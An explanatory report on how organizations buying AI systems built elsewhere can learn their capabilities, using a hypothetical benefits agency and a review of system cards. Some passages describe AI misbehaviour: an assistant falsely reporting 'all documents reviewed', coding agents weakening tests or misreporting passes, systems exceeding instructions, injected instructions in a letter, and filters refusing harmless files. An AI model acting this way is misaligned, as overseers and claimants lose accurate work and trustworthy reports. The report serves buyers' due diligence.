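# What an organization must learn about the capabilities of an AI system built elsewhere before deploying it

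## How AI built by one organization comes to be used by another

Most organizations that use artificial intelligence did not make it. A hospital, a bank or a ministry pays one company for a product that runs on a model another company trained. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) recounts that early machine-learning teams mostly collected their own data and built and tested their own models. Over two decades, teams outsourced more of this work, including data labelling early on. Outsourcing sped up sharply after 2022, when general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude gave businesses ready-made systems to adapt. Buying saves the cost of training, but the organization answerable for using the AI must then learn from others, or find out for itself, what the AI can do.

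### An invented example: the benefits agency

A hypothetical government agency that pays disability benefits receives thousands of letters, medical reports and scanned forms every week. It buys a "document assistant", which reads each claimant's file and produces a one-page summary for the caseworker. The company that sells the assistant rents the underlying model from a cloud company, which resells access on behalf of the firm that trained the model.

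The firm that trained the model is the developer, and the company that put the model into a product is the integrator. The agency is the buyer. The vendor is whoever sells the system to the buyer, which here is the integrator, because the agency signs its contract with that company. If the agency had rented the model directly from the cloud company, the cloud company would be the vendor. In EU law, "deployer" means the organization that uses the system, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the companies between the developer and the user.

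The developer trained a model, which is a network of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. The agency uses a system, which consists of that model plus the integrator's standing instructions, a search tool over the case files and a filter on the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The developer in the example can test its model as much as it likes, but it has never seen the agency's system.

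Suppose the developer's testers find that when a figure on a scanned form is too faint to read, the model usually puts a plausible figure in the summary. When they add an instruction to mark unreadable figures, the model marks nearly all of them. Flagging faint figures is therefore a capability of the model, which means something it can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Filling them in is a propensity, which means something it tends to do in ordinary use. A buyer who asks whether the assistant can detect unreadable entries will truthfully be told that it can, but will still be surprised when it fills them in with made-up figures.

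The testers record that fact in an internal report, along with the error rate and the instruction that fixes the problem. In the model card, its published account of the model, the developer states only that accuracy may fall on low-quality images. The cloud company passes on a link to the card. The integrator's engineers read the line and think it unremarkable, and the agency receives a manual that advises staff to check important outputs. Nobody lied, but everyone shortened the text a little, and the agency never received the part it needed.

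In a less innocent version, the integrator discovers the made-up figures in its own trials a month before bids are due. The tender includes no questions about faint scans, so the sales team demonstrates the product on clean ones and doesn't disclose the trial results.

It may also be that nobody ever knows about a problem. For example, the developer tests the model on crisp, typed documents and finds nothing wrong. The integrator then shrinks every image before sending it to the model to save on computing bills, which makes legible print faint. Neither company sees anything wrong with its own work, and the errors begin when the system processes real files.

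Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organization may be unaware of risks in the AI it uses, and these reasons closely fit the last two versions. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality; it may not realize that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. They add that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models. The developer in the example had never heard of the agency's disability form, so it could hardly have warned the agency about a shrunken scan of it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a similar case, a customer-service chatbot whose model, hosting, safety filters and personalization come from different parties, none of whom necessarily sees the whole system.

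That is argument and illustration. Hopkins and colleagues tried to measure the loss of information along a chain, for one special kind of information. They imagined a hiring tool assembled from several firms' models, each feeding the next, where the last firm must explain its decisions. An "explanation" here is a linear approximation: it gives how much the output would move if each input moved slightly. No firm can probe the others' models, so each combines an explanation of its own model with the one it received from upstream. If *e* is the expected squared error in the explanation at the top of a chain of *d* models, they proved that the error at the bottom is at most

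C^(d−1) · e + K · (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where C and K are constants that depend on the size and noise of the explanations. When C is above one, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small networks and artificial data, the explanations assembled along the chain drifted further from the correct ones as the chain grew longer or wider. A person who relied on them to reverse a decision would have had to change more about themselves than was necessary.

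The result supports only a narrow claim, that errors compound when each firm reworks what it received before passing it on. A sentence in a model card is not a linear approximation, and companies can copy it down a chain of any length without error. The benefits agency therefore has a reason to ask for the developer's original test report rather than the integrator's account of it.

### How many organizations buy, and how many build

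The agency's situation is common. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 private firms by telephone between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI. Among those that used AI for language, 71% had bought it ready-made, 9% had paid an outside company to develop it, and 14% had developed it in-house. The 14% includes firms that adapted existing software, and those may well depend on another organization's model. Respondents mostly explained the choice by cost or lack of expertise. One large firm gave a reason that would also make it hard to write a specification: "we don't know [precisely] what we want from it".

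Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies publish. The 2025 lists contain more than 3,600 uses, but most entries don't say how the AI was developed. Of the 1,600 or so that do, about 63% involved contractors, alone or alongside agency staff. Among fully deployed uses, the share was 72%. Brookings offers two possible explanations for the difference. Agencies may be getting better at building AI, so that newer projects are more often their own, or they may build prototypes that only contractors manage to bring into service.

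Smaller governments have less choice about whether to build AI or get it from others. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. The sample leaned towards large cities, so the share without that capacity is probably higher nationally.

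These figures describe 2025 or earlier, and use was rising fast. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

### The routes by which AI arrives

How much a buyer can find out depends a good deal on how the AI came through the door.

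An agency has its best chance to learn about an AI system when it buys under a direct contract, because it can put questions in the tender, score the answers and write promises into the agreement. How much it learns still depends on the seller. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo to US agencies, observes that more information is generally available from sources closer to the developer. When an agency buys from a reseller or integrator, what it can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate through that intermediary. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied also had to sign contracts before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms after harms surfaced.

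With a government-wide catalogue, a central purchasing body agrees prices and terms once, and other agencies order from the list. This is quick, but the agencies rely on whatever questions the central body thought to ask. US cities can similarly "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, often without reopening it to add terms about AI. Cheap or free tools may bypass both routes. City employees could often buy a subscription on a purchasing card, sign up for a free service or accept a donated product, all on the vendor's standard terms. One city's IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department knew little about what other departments bought below the cost threshold.

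Many of these purchases, however they are contracted, are of a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers that the vendor or a cloud company controls and the buyer sends documents over the internet. The buyer can try inputs and look at outputs but can't examine the model's internals, and unless the contract fixes a version, it may not be able to keep the model it tested. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream update can break products built on the old model, and that the companies downstream may be unable to undo the change. This is a problem for an integrator that relies on a hosted model and also for its customer, who may not know about it.

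With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and the agency downloads them and runs them on its own machines. The model stays the same until the agency changes it, and staff can test it for as long as the budget lasts. But there may be no seller to question and no negotiated contract containing promises about the model. Vought's memo therefore exempts models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence from its contract requirements, and tells them to make their own checks. The developer may also have published little about the training data.

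Finally, AI can come as a feature of software that the buyer wanted for some other reason or already has. GAO, the congressional auditor, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance, and that the vendor included a chatbot that no requirement had called for. If the benefits agency's case-management software gained a chatbot in a routine update, every caseworker would have one on screen without the agency having requested it. Quite possibly nobody would have asked any questions about it, because nobody had decided to acquire AI.

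### Why AI is harder to specify than ordinary software

When the agency buys a payments program, it can write down what the program must do. If the program rounds to the nearest cent, a programmer wrote a line that makes it round, and another programmer can find that line. A model's developer trains it on very large amounts of data, and it picks up patterns from the data instead of following hand-written instructions. So nobody at the developer has a complete list of what the model can do, and the developer has to test it to find out, as anyone else would.

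Full disclosure of how a system was trained would still leave the deploying organization uncertain about what the system can do. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict even with complete information about the training setup. They conclude that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new abilities.

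Purchasing practices have not adapted to AI. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, IT reviewers commonly checked a product's security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing software. They tended to assume that the vendor had programmed it correctly, which is reasonable for a payments program. Because they assumed the same of AI products, they did not typically ask whether those products worked at all, or whether they worked on data unlike their training data.

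The model's generality makes the specification even harder to write, because specifying one function does not remove the others. The agency ordered summaries, but the same model can probably also translate, write computer code, offer an opinion on a diagnosis and draft a persuasive letter refusing the claim. Unless the integrator has blocked these uses, a caseworker can get any of them by typing a request. The agency also cannot infer one ability from another as it would with a new employee. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

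Developers and integrators also surround models with scaffolding, which is additional software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and act on other programs. These additions can change what a system can do even when the model is the same one the developer tested. With permission to write to the case file, the document assistant that could otherwise only misreport a claimant's income can change it in the record. With access to a second database, it can assemble a profile of the claimant that no one asked for.

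If the integrator trains the model further on its own data, the model may lose properties that the developer built in. Hopkins and colleagues examined this with fairness constraints, such as a requirement that a model's predictions be statistically independent of a person's sex or race. Further training could undo such a constraint, though this made other outcomes the integrator wanted worse. A developer's assurance about its model is therefore weak evidence about an integrator's modified version.

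The agency can still specify results under particular conditions, rather than a list of functions. For example, it can require that, on a sample of its own scanned forms, no more than a set number of summaries per thousand contain a figure that is absent from the file. Someone at the agency has to know enough about faint scans to think of writing this requirement.

### Who bears the consequences

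The assistant's errors affect the claimant first. If it records an illegible income of $1,100 as $1,900, a disabled person may lose a payment without ever learning why. Reed and colleagues call people in this position "recipients", meaning those who experience what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

The agency made the decision and has to answer for it. Reed and colleagues studied regulated businesses, such as banks and online platforms, where the user of the AI is expected to manage risks it may know nothing about. They think no single party should bear every duty, and propose dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could control. The user would still be primarily responsible under their proposal. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces a similar problem in recruitment under EU law. A personnel department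 must be able to explain clearly to a rejected applicant what role the AI played in the decision, using information passed down from the model's developer through the company that built the hiring software.

A contract could shift some of the burden back to suppliers. But in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, contracts tended to commit the city to keep paying while giving the vendor little obligation to remedy harms. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor checked its contract and found that it was entitled to five support calls.

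The same interviews suggest how buyers end up in that position. Vendors did not report basic information about their systems unless someone asked. In one chatbot purchase, the city's team never considered hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact, and did not discuss inaccuracy with the vendor at all. These are a few employees' recollections from late 2023 and early 2024. A city buying a chatbot today would probably think to ask about hallucination, but it might not think of the question about faint scans. A procurement specialist whose job was to protect the city from the risks of AI told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

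## Which facts about capability a buyer needs

An organization considering an AI system has to decide whether to buy it, what data and programs to connect it to, how much of its work people should check, which uses to forbid, and when to switch it off. It could ask the seller hundreds of questions, but most of the answers would not affect these decisions. A fact about capability is worth asking for if some possible answer would change at least one of them. By that test a buyer needs seven kinds of fact.

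1. How well the system does the buyer's own task, on the buyer's own cases. A poor result is a reason not to buy.
2. How the system fails, how often, and on which cases. This determines how much people must check and gives the buyer a number at which to stop.
3. What the system can do that the buyer did not ask for, such as finding flaws in software, identifying people from photographs or operating other programs. This bears on what to connect and what to forbid.
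4. How much more the system can do with better tools, more computing time or further training. If the answer is "a lot", access that looked safe in the tests may not be.
5. What the system tends to do in ordinary use, such as exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. This limits how much it should do unwatched.
6. Which requests the system refuses, and who can change that. The buyer has to forbid by its own means whatever the safeguards don't reliably block.
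7. How unsure the developer is about its own answers. The more doubt there is, the smaller the first deployment should be.

### The buyer's own cases

Suppose a vendor tells the benefits agency that its document assistant gets every figure right in 98% of summaries. The agency needs to know the rate for disability claims on its own forms, some of which are poor photocopies. It also needs to know the error rates of the alternatives. A 2% error rate would be an improvement if caseworkers who write summaries by hand make a mistake in 3% of files, but the agency would have no reason to buy AI if a simple program that copies fields from the forms makes a mistake in 1%. *Key questions to ask*, an Open Contracting Partnership guide for public buyers, includes the same comparison with rule-based software.

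A good average can also hide bad results for some claimants. The generative AI profile (2024) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists unequal performance between groups or languages among the risks it covers. The agency deploying the assistant might find that it does well on typed English reports and badly on handwritten Spanish ones. It could then use the assistant for the first and leave the second to staff.

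The location of the errors matters as much as their number. At 98% accuracy, about 200 of the week's 10,000 summaries are wrong. If the errors are scattered evenly, caseworkers must check every file to find them all. If the errors are all in the 1,000 files with faint scans, caseworkers need to check only those. An agency that knows only the error rate will either check far too much or miss most of the errors.

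### Capabilities nobody ordered

An unrequested capability is something the system can do that the buyer did not ask for and may not want. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that it allows users at every level of access to search source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. An organization that rents the model to summarize letters therefore also gets a system that is good at finding security flaws. NIST's risk list includes that ability and de-anonymization, which means working out who a person is from data meant to conceal their identity.

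Such capabilities could be used at the benefits agency even if it expects none of its staff to ask for them. A caseworker might ask out of curiosity or spite. A claimant's letter could contain text that the model treats as an instruction. And a system that works through long tasks by itself may use a skill nobody asked it to use to get around an obstacle.

The agency can't get a complete inventory of such abilities, but it doesn't need one. It can list everything the assistant can read, change or contact, and ask what a very able person could do with each item. Skill at finding software flaws is harmless if the assistant can open only scanned letters. But a system that can match faces could identify a claimant's relatives from the photographs in medical reports. If the integrator later lets the assistant send email, the agency has to go through the list again.

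### What "cannot" means

A vendor's claim that its system cannot do something usually rests on tests that the system failed. How much those tests reveal depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time or train the model further. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not do the task with the effort the testers made, and a better-equipped attempt might succeed.

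The effort can make a large difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models narrow hacking exercises and varied how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) each attempt could use. The testers expressed skill as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million.

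Anyone can buy that extra effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 50 million tokens would cost between $400 and $2,000. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on attacks against simulated networks and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

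Extra computing raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with computing budgets well above what evaluators usually allow. The average score rose by 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, though the gain varied widely between models. It rose by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, where answers about health are graded against doctors' criteria. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

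The document assistant probably resembles the health test more than the hacking exercises, because it gets no feedback when it misreads a number. The agency should therefore be sceptical of a vendor who promises to fix the errors with a more expensive "thinking" mode. Sending the scans at full size might help more, and a vendor who reports that the assistant "cannot read faint figures" should state the image size it used.

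A claim that a system can do a task needs as much care as a claim that it cannot. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and credited it with the best one. In runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests when they counted only the first or last answer instead. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. This matters for a caseworker, who receives one summary rather than the best of twelve.

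Further training can make a model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, or it can extend that reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first "elicitation" and the second "creation". If an integrator has trained the model further, the agency can't easily tell which occurred, so someone should repeat the tests behind the developer's claims about what the model cannot do. Developers can also be vague about later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 25% on this point because the policy acknowledged the uncertainty without quantifying it.

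### Tendencies, safeguards and doubt

A buyer also needs to ask about the system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Suppose the assistant skips four pages of a sixty-page file and writes "all documents reviewed" at the foot of the summary. It was able to read the pages, so a test of capability would not have revealed the problem. This false report is worse than an ordinary error because the agency's caseworkers rely on the summary to decide whether to open the file, and they have no reason to open it if they believe every page was reviewed.

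The agency will struggle to discover rare tendencies on its own. If the assistant misreports its work once in 10,000 files, a trial on 200 files has about a 2% chance of including even one instance. In full use, it would happen about once a week. A developer or integrator with many customers sees far more files than one agency does, so the agency should ask what rare tendencies they have seen. A buyer can test for more common tendencies during acceptance testing.

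A buyer can easily mistake a safeguard for a lack of capability. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable has stronger filters on cybersecurity and biology than Mythos, which vetted organizations can apply to use. If Fable refuses a request, the buyer learns something about the filter but very little about what the underlying model can do.

Filters can also affect work unrelated to the danger they guard against. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a query to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes the request was harmless. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own table of test scores for the next version, Fable 5.1. The table shows that cybersecurity safeguards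 lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity.

The files that cause the benefits agency trouble are likely to be medical. A filter meant to block discussion of self-harm might refuse to summarize the file of a claimant who has attempted suicide, or might pass the file to a weaker model without any notice. Before it buys, the agency needs to know whether this can happen and who controls the filter. It cannot count on the filter for protection if the integrator can switch it off with a setting, and it cannot correct a mistaken refusal if only the developer can adjust the filter.

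A buyer also needs to know how sure the developer is of its own conclusions. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour as "low", up from "very low", partly because recent incidents had left it less sure.

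A benefits agency has little use for a weapons assessment, but it could use an equally candid account of how the system handles faint scans. A vendor can write "no known issues" on a tender form whether it tested thoroughly or never looked for problems. Thorough testing might justify a launch across the whole agency, while a lack of testing calls for limiting the launch to one office, with a caseworker checking every summary.

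### A military planner and a bank's coding agent

The seven kinds of fact stay the same for other buyers, but their weight changes a great deal.

An army staff might buy a tool that reads intelligence and logistics reports and proposes plans for moving a brigade. The staff can't test the tool on a future war, so it has to rely on exercises and past campaigns, and an opponent will feed the tool false reports. An average score is therefore less useful to the staff than it was to the benefits agency. The staff would learn more from how the tool fails when someone tries to deceive it, and from how far the developer trusts its test results under other conditions.

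An army also needs to know what the tool can do under two levels of elicitation. A staff officer may have an hour to produce a plan, so the army needs to know what the tool can do in an hour. An opponent who steals a copy may have months and a large computing budget, so the army should judge the damage from a theft by what the tool can do with that much effort. The army should pay particular attention to whether the tool can infer a secret operation from unclassified fuel orders, even though nobody requested that capability. If it can, the army may have to classify the tool's output more highly than any of its inputs.

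Safeguards that are a nuisance in other uses become a central concern for the army, because a refusal to discuss weapons could stop planning in the middle of an operation. An update that the developer sends out overnight could do the same, so the army needs to know who can change the tool and whether it can keep the version it tested. It should also ask whether the tool tends to propose more forceful options than human planners do, since tired staff may adopt whatever plan the tool shows them.

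In the next example, a bank buys an agent that reads the bank's software, writes changes and runs them. For the benefits agency, the ability to find security flaws was incidental, and the agency could make it harmless by limiting access. The bank can't do that, because it wants an agent that understands code well enough to repair it, and the agent could use much the same understanding to break it. The bank's decisions are therefore mostly about access: which programs the agent may open, whether it can reach the live payment system, and whose passwords it can use.

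Coding also benefits from extra computing, and a coding agent may run for hours. The bank should ask for results at the amount of computing it will pay for, because a test with less could understate both the benefit and the danger. Unlike the agency, the bank can run the new code and see whether it works. It loses this advantage if the agent tends to weaken the tests or falsely report that they passed, so a figure for misreporting may be more useful to the bank than another point on a coding benchmark. If the bank plans to use a filtered model, it should look up that model's scores rather than those of the less restricted version.

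### Whether the list asks too much

Someone buying a $30-a-month transcription tool might well find these requirements absurd. The vendor may be three people with no test laboratory, and a long questionnaire would mostly favor large companies with staff to fill it in. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) warn buyers against unnecessary burdens that would keep start-ups and small firms from bidding. Delay can also hurt claimants, who wait for their money while the agency waits for answers. The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a US memo from January 2026, tells staff to separate high-impact from low-impact uses and suggests bonuses for people who accept risk responsibly.

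The objection is a good argument against asking every vendor everything. How much a buyer asks should depend on what the system can access and what happens to people when it goes wrong. A buyer needs only a minute's thought about a model that suggests canteen menus, but should ask all seven questions if the same model is connected to payment records, even if it costs less.

Price and product type are poor guides to what an AI system can access and how serious the consequences of using it could be. The Interior memo does not apply to common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. But the UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* gives a video-conferencing suite as an example of how AI can arrive in a product that the buyer chose for its call quality. If the agency discusses claimants on those calls, an AI feature that transcribes the calls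 has access to medical details.

It can also be unclear how consequential a use is. Under the Interior memo, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is the primary basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. Whether the benefits agency's summary meets this definition depends on how caseworkers use it. The agency could argue that caseworkers make the decisions and the summary only informs them, but a caseworker who reads only the summary has no other basis for deciding.

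Even for the smallest purchase, the buyer needs to know what the system can read, change or contact, and whether the vendor can alter any of this without asking the buyer. Otherwise, the buyer does not know that the purchase is low-risk.

In practice, few public buyers are likely to ask too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which 77% of provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency. It proposes tiers of review based on risk, so a low-risk system, such as one for canteen menus, would need little paperwork.

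### What published guides cover

NIST's generative AI profile comes closest to covering the seven kinds of fact. Its twelve risks include confident false statements, unequal performance, several unrequested capabilities and poor vetting of suppliers. None of the twelve definitions covers a system that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done. NIST deliberately left out risks that it considered speculative in July 2024, so the list is now dated. At the time, NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. Two years later, Anthropic's judgement of Fable 5.1 was considerably less reassuring.

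British guidance concentrates on data, bias and whether staff can understand the system's results. The 2020 guidelines acknowledge that an AI system's functions and consequences often become clear only in deployment, and they recommend "go/no go" points at which a project can stop. But none of their ten main considerations is about finding out what else the system can do. The Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance*, a checklist from the UK's central purchasing body, covers data quality, switching costs and intellectual property, but not unrequested capabilities, elicitation or propensities.

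The most detailed standard for this purpose is IEEE 3119, a 177-page document that the engineering association IEEE (2025) published in May 2025. It takes procurement teams through defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training*, a course based on the standard, participants learn to judge whether a product is fit for purpose, safe, explainable and built with quality inputs. All seven kinds of fact could fit under those headings, but "fit for purpose" directs attention to the function the buyer ordered, and the word "safe" is unlikely to make someone think of elicitation if they have never heard of it.

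Newer advice does not always fill the gap. The vendor section of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a due-diligence file containing the provider's legal status, a summary of its training data and its certifications. It sensibly recommends that the buyer update the file when the model version changes, but the file does not cover what the model can do.

US state and local governments have a more direct tool, the AI FactSheet, a form that asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about matters such as the system's design, its data and how they evaluated it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who fill in or read these forms and analysed 39 completed ones. They found that governments often wanted the answers for due diligence, while vendors often regarded the form as marketing.

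## What model cards and system cards tell a buyer, and what they leave out

When a buyer asks what a model can do, the vendor often replies with a link to a document the developer has already published. This is a model card if it describes the model alone, or a system card if it also covers the filters, tools and instructions around the model. Developers use the two names loosely. Anthropic, for example, changed one "model card" to "system card" in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 a day after publishing it. The document is free, and it may contain more test results than the buyer could produce. But the developer wrote it for several audiences, and buyers were probably not the main one.

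### From two pages to two hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a standard record, called a model card, with each model, so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. The card was originally meant to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections: basic facts about the model, intended uses, "factors", performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings or advice.

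"Factors" meant anything that might make the results vary, including the groups of people in the data and the equipment that captured it. A developer who filled in that section for the benefits agency's model would have had to consider whether different scanners might change its results.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that Mitchell and colleagues included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model did one job, so a buyer would mostly ask how well it did that job and for whom it did it badly, and a short card could cover both.

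Other researchers proposed similar records at about the same time. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested "datasheets" for training datasets. A group at IBM suggested that AI suppliers issue declarations of conformity, which manufacturers in other industries use to state that a product meets a standard. IBM's proposal came closest to what the benefits agency needs, because it covered the finished service customers buy.

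Then developers began to sell models that had no single purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a policy that tied the release of a model to tests for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Both companies used system cards to publish the results.

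By July 2025 such tests affected the release of everyday office products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* covers a product that browses the web and makes slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards.

The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how far the emphasis has moved. Hallucinations, the problem that would trouble the benefits agency most, get about one page. The alignment chapter, which covers whether the model stays within its instructions and avoids deceiving people, has about 23. About 28 more cover whether people can catch misbehaviour by monitoring the model, and the assessment of severe risks follows on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months later, the severe-risk assessment comes near the front.

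Developers have good reasons to do this work, as does the public to want it, but the cards now mainly serve readers judging whether the developer should have released the model. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted to help readers decide which model to use.

### One card, read for a purchase

Suppose the integrator tells the benefits agency that its document assistant will now run on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026. In an afternoon, an official could read the executive summary of the system card, the launch announcement, and the account of an outside test by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. What follows compares these three texts with the seven kinds of fact a buyer needs.

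1. The buyer's own task: absent. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the official learns that one early tester moved 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and that the model cut a web application's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts. Anthropic could not have reported on disability forms, because it has none.
2. How the system fails: partly answered. In the card, Anthropic names areas where Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5, among them requests about illegal substances and long conversations about tracking and surveillance. These are failures to refuse or deflect. They don't help the agency decide which summaries a caseworker must check.
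3. Unrequested capabilities: partly answered. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. On every cybersecurity test in the card it matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the previous top model. The categories come from a policy on catastrophic risk, so a humbler skill, such as matching a claimant's face to other photographs, falls outside them.
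4. What more effort would bring out: partly answered. To measure skill at covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a variant of the model with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and set the model five tasks, chosen to show whether it could speed up AI research. The agency can't infer much from this about reading bad scans with a larger computing budget.
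5. What the system tends to do: answered, for the model. Anthropic ran it through thousands of simulated scenarios and reports that it is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it.
6. Safeguards: partly answered. Anthropic has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works to reduce false alarms in its filters. The agency can take this as a warning that the filters may stop some harmless files, and that their behaviour will change at a date nobody has announced. Any filter that the integrator adds is a separate matter.
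7. The developer's doubts: partly answered. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from the model's own behaviour as low, and METR calls its own evaluation preliminary. Neither judgement concerns everyday accuracy.

This marking is generous, since "partly answered" often means that Anthropic answered a related question instead. The fifth entry is still useful, because the agency could never run thousands of scenarios itself. A buyer considering OpenAI's model would find a result even closer to its concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Skipping four unreadable pages without mentioning them would be an omission of this kind.

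The official should also notice the terms of METR's outside test. METR received no payment, which helps its independence. It drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own risk policy or to assess the model's alignment. The launch announcement's phrase "tested before release by external evaluators" is true, but METR's part of that testing had little to do with whether the model suits a benefits office.

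### How much developers and integrators disclose

Anthropic's card is among the fuller ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Scores varied widely, with IBM receiving 95 and xAI and Midjourney receiving 14 each.

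The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Some of that drop may come from changes in method, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The total score is a poor guide for a buyer. By the index's own grouping, only 14 of the 100 indicators concern a model's capabilities, its risks and the measures against those risks. Others cover water use, the pay of data workers or the company's organization chart. And a company earns a point for disclosing a result, whether good or bad.

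On the indicators most relevant to a buyer, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluations but said little about how they ran them, often too little for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it memorized the answers.

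IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which focus on business customers, were consistently more open than companies that sell mainly to consumers or to both consumers and businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions. But the benefits agency may not get a model from one of these four companies, because most finished products depend on models from a few others.

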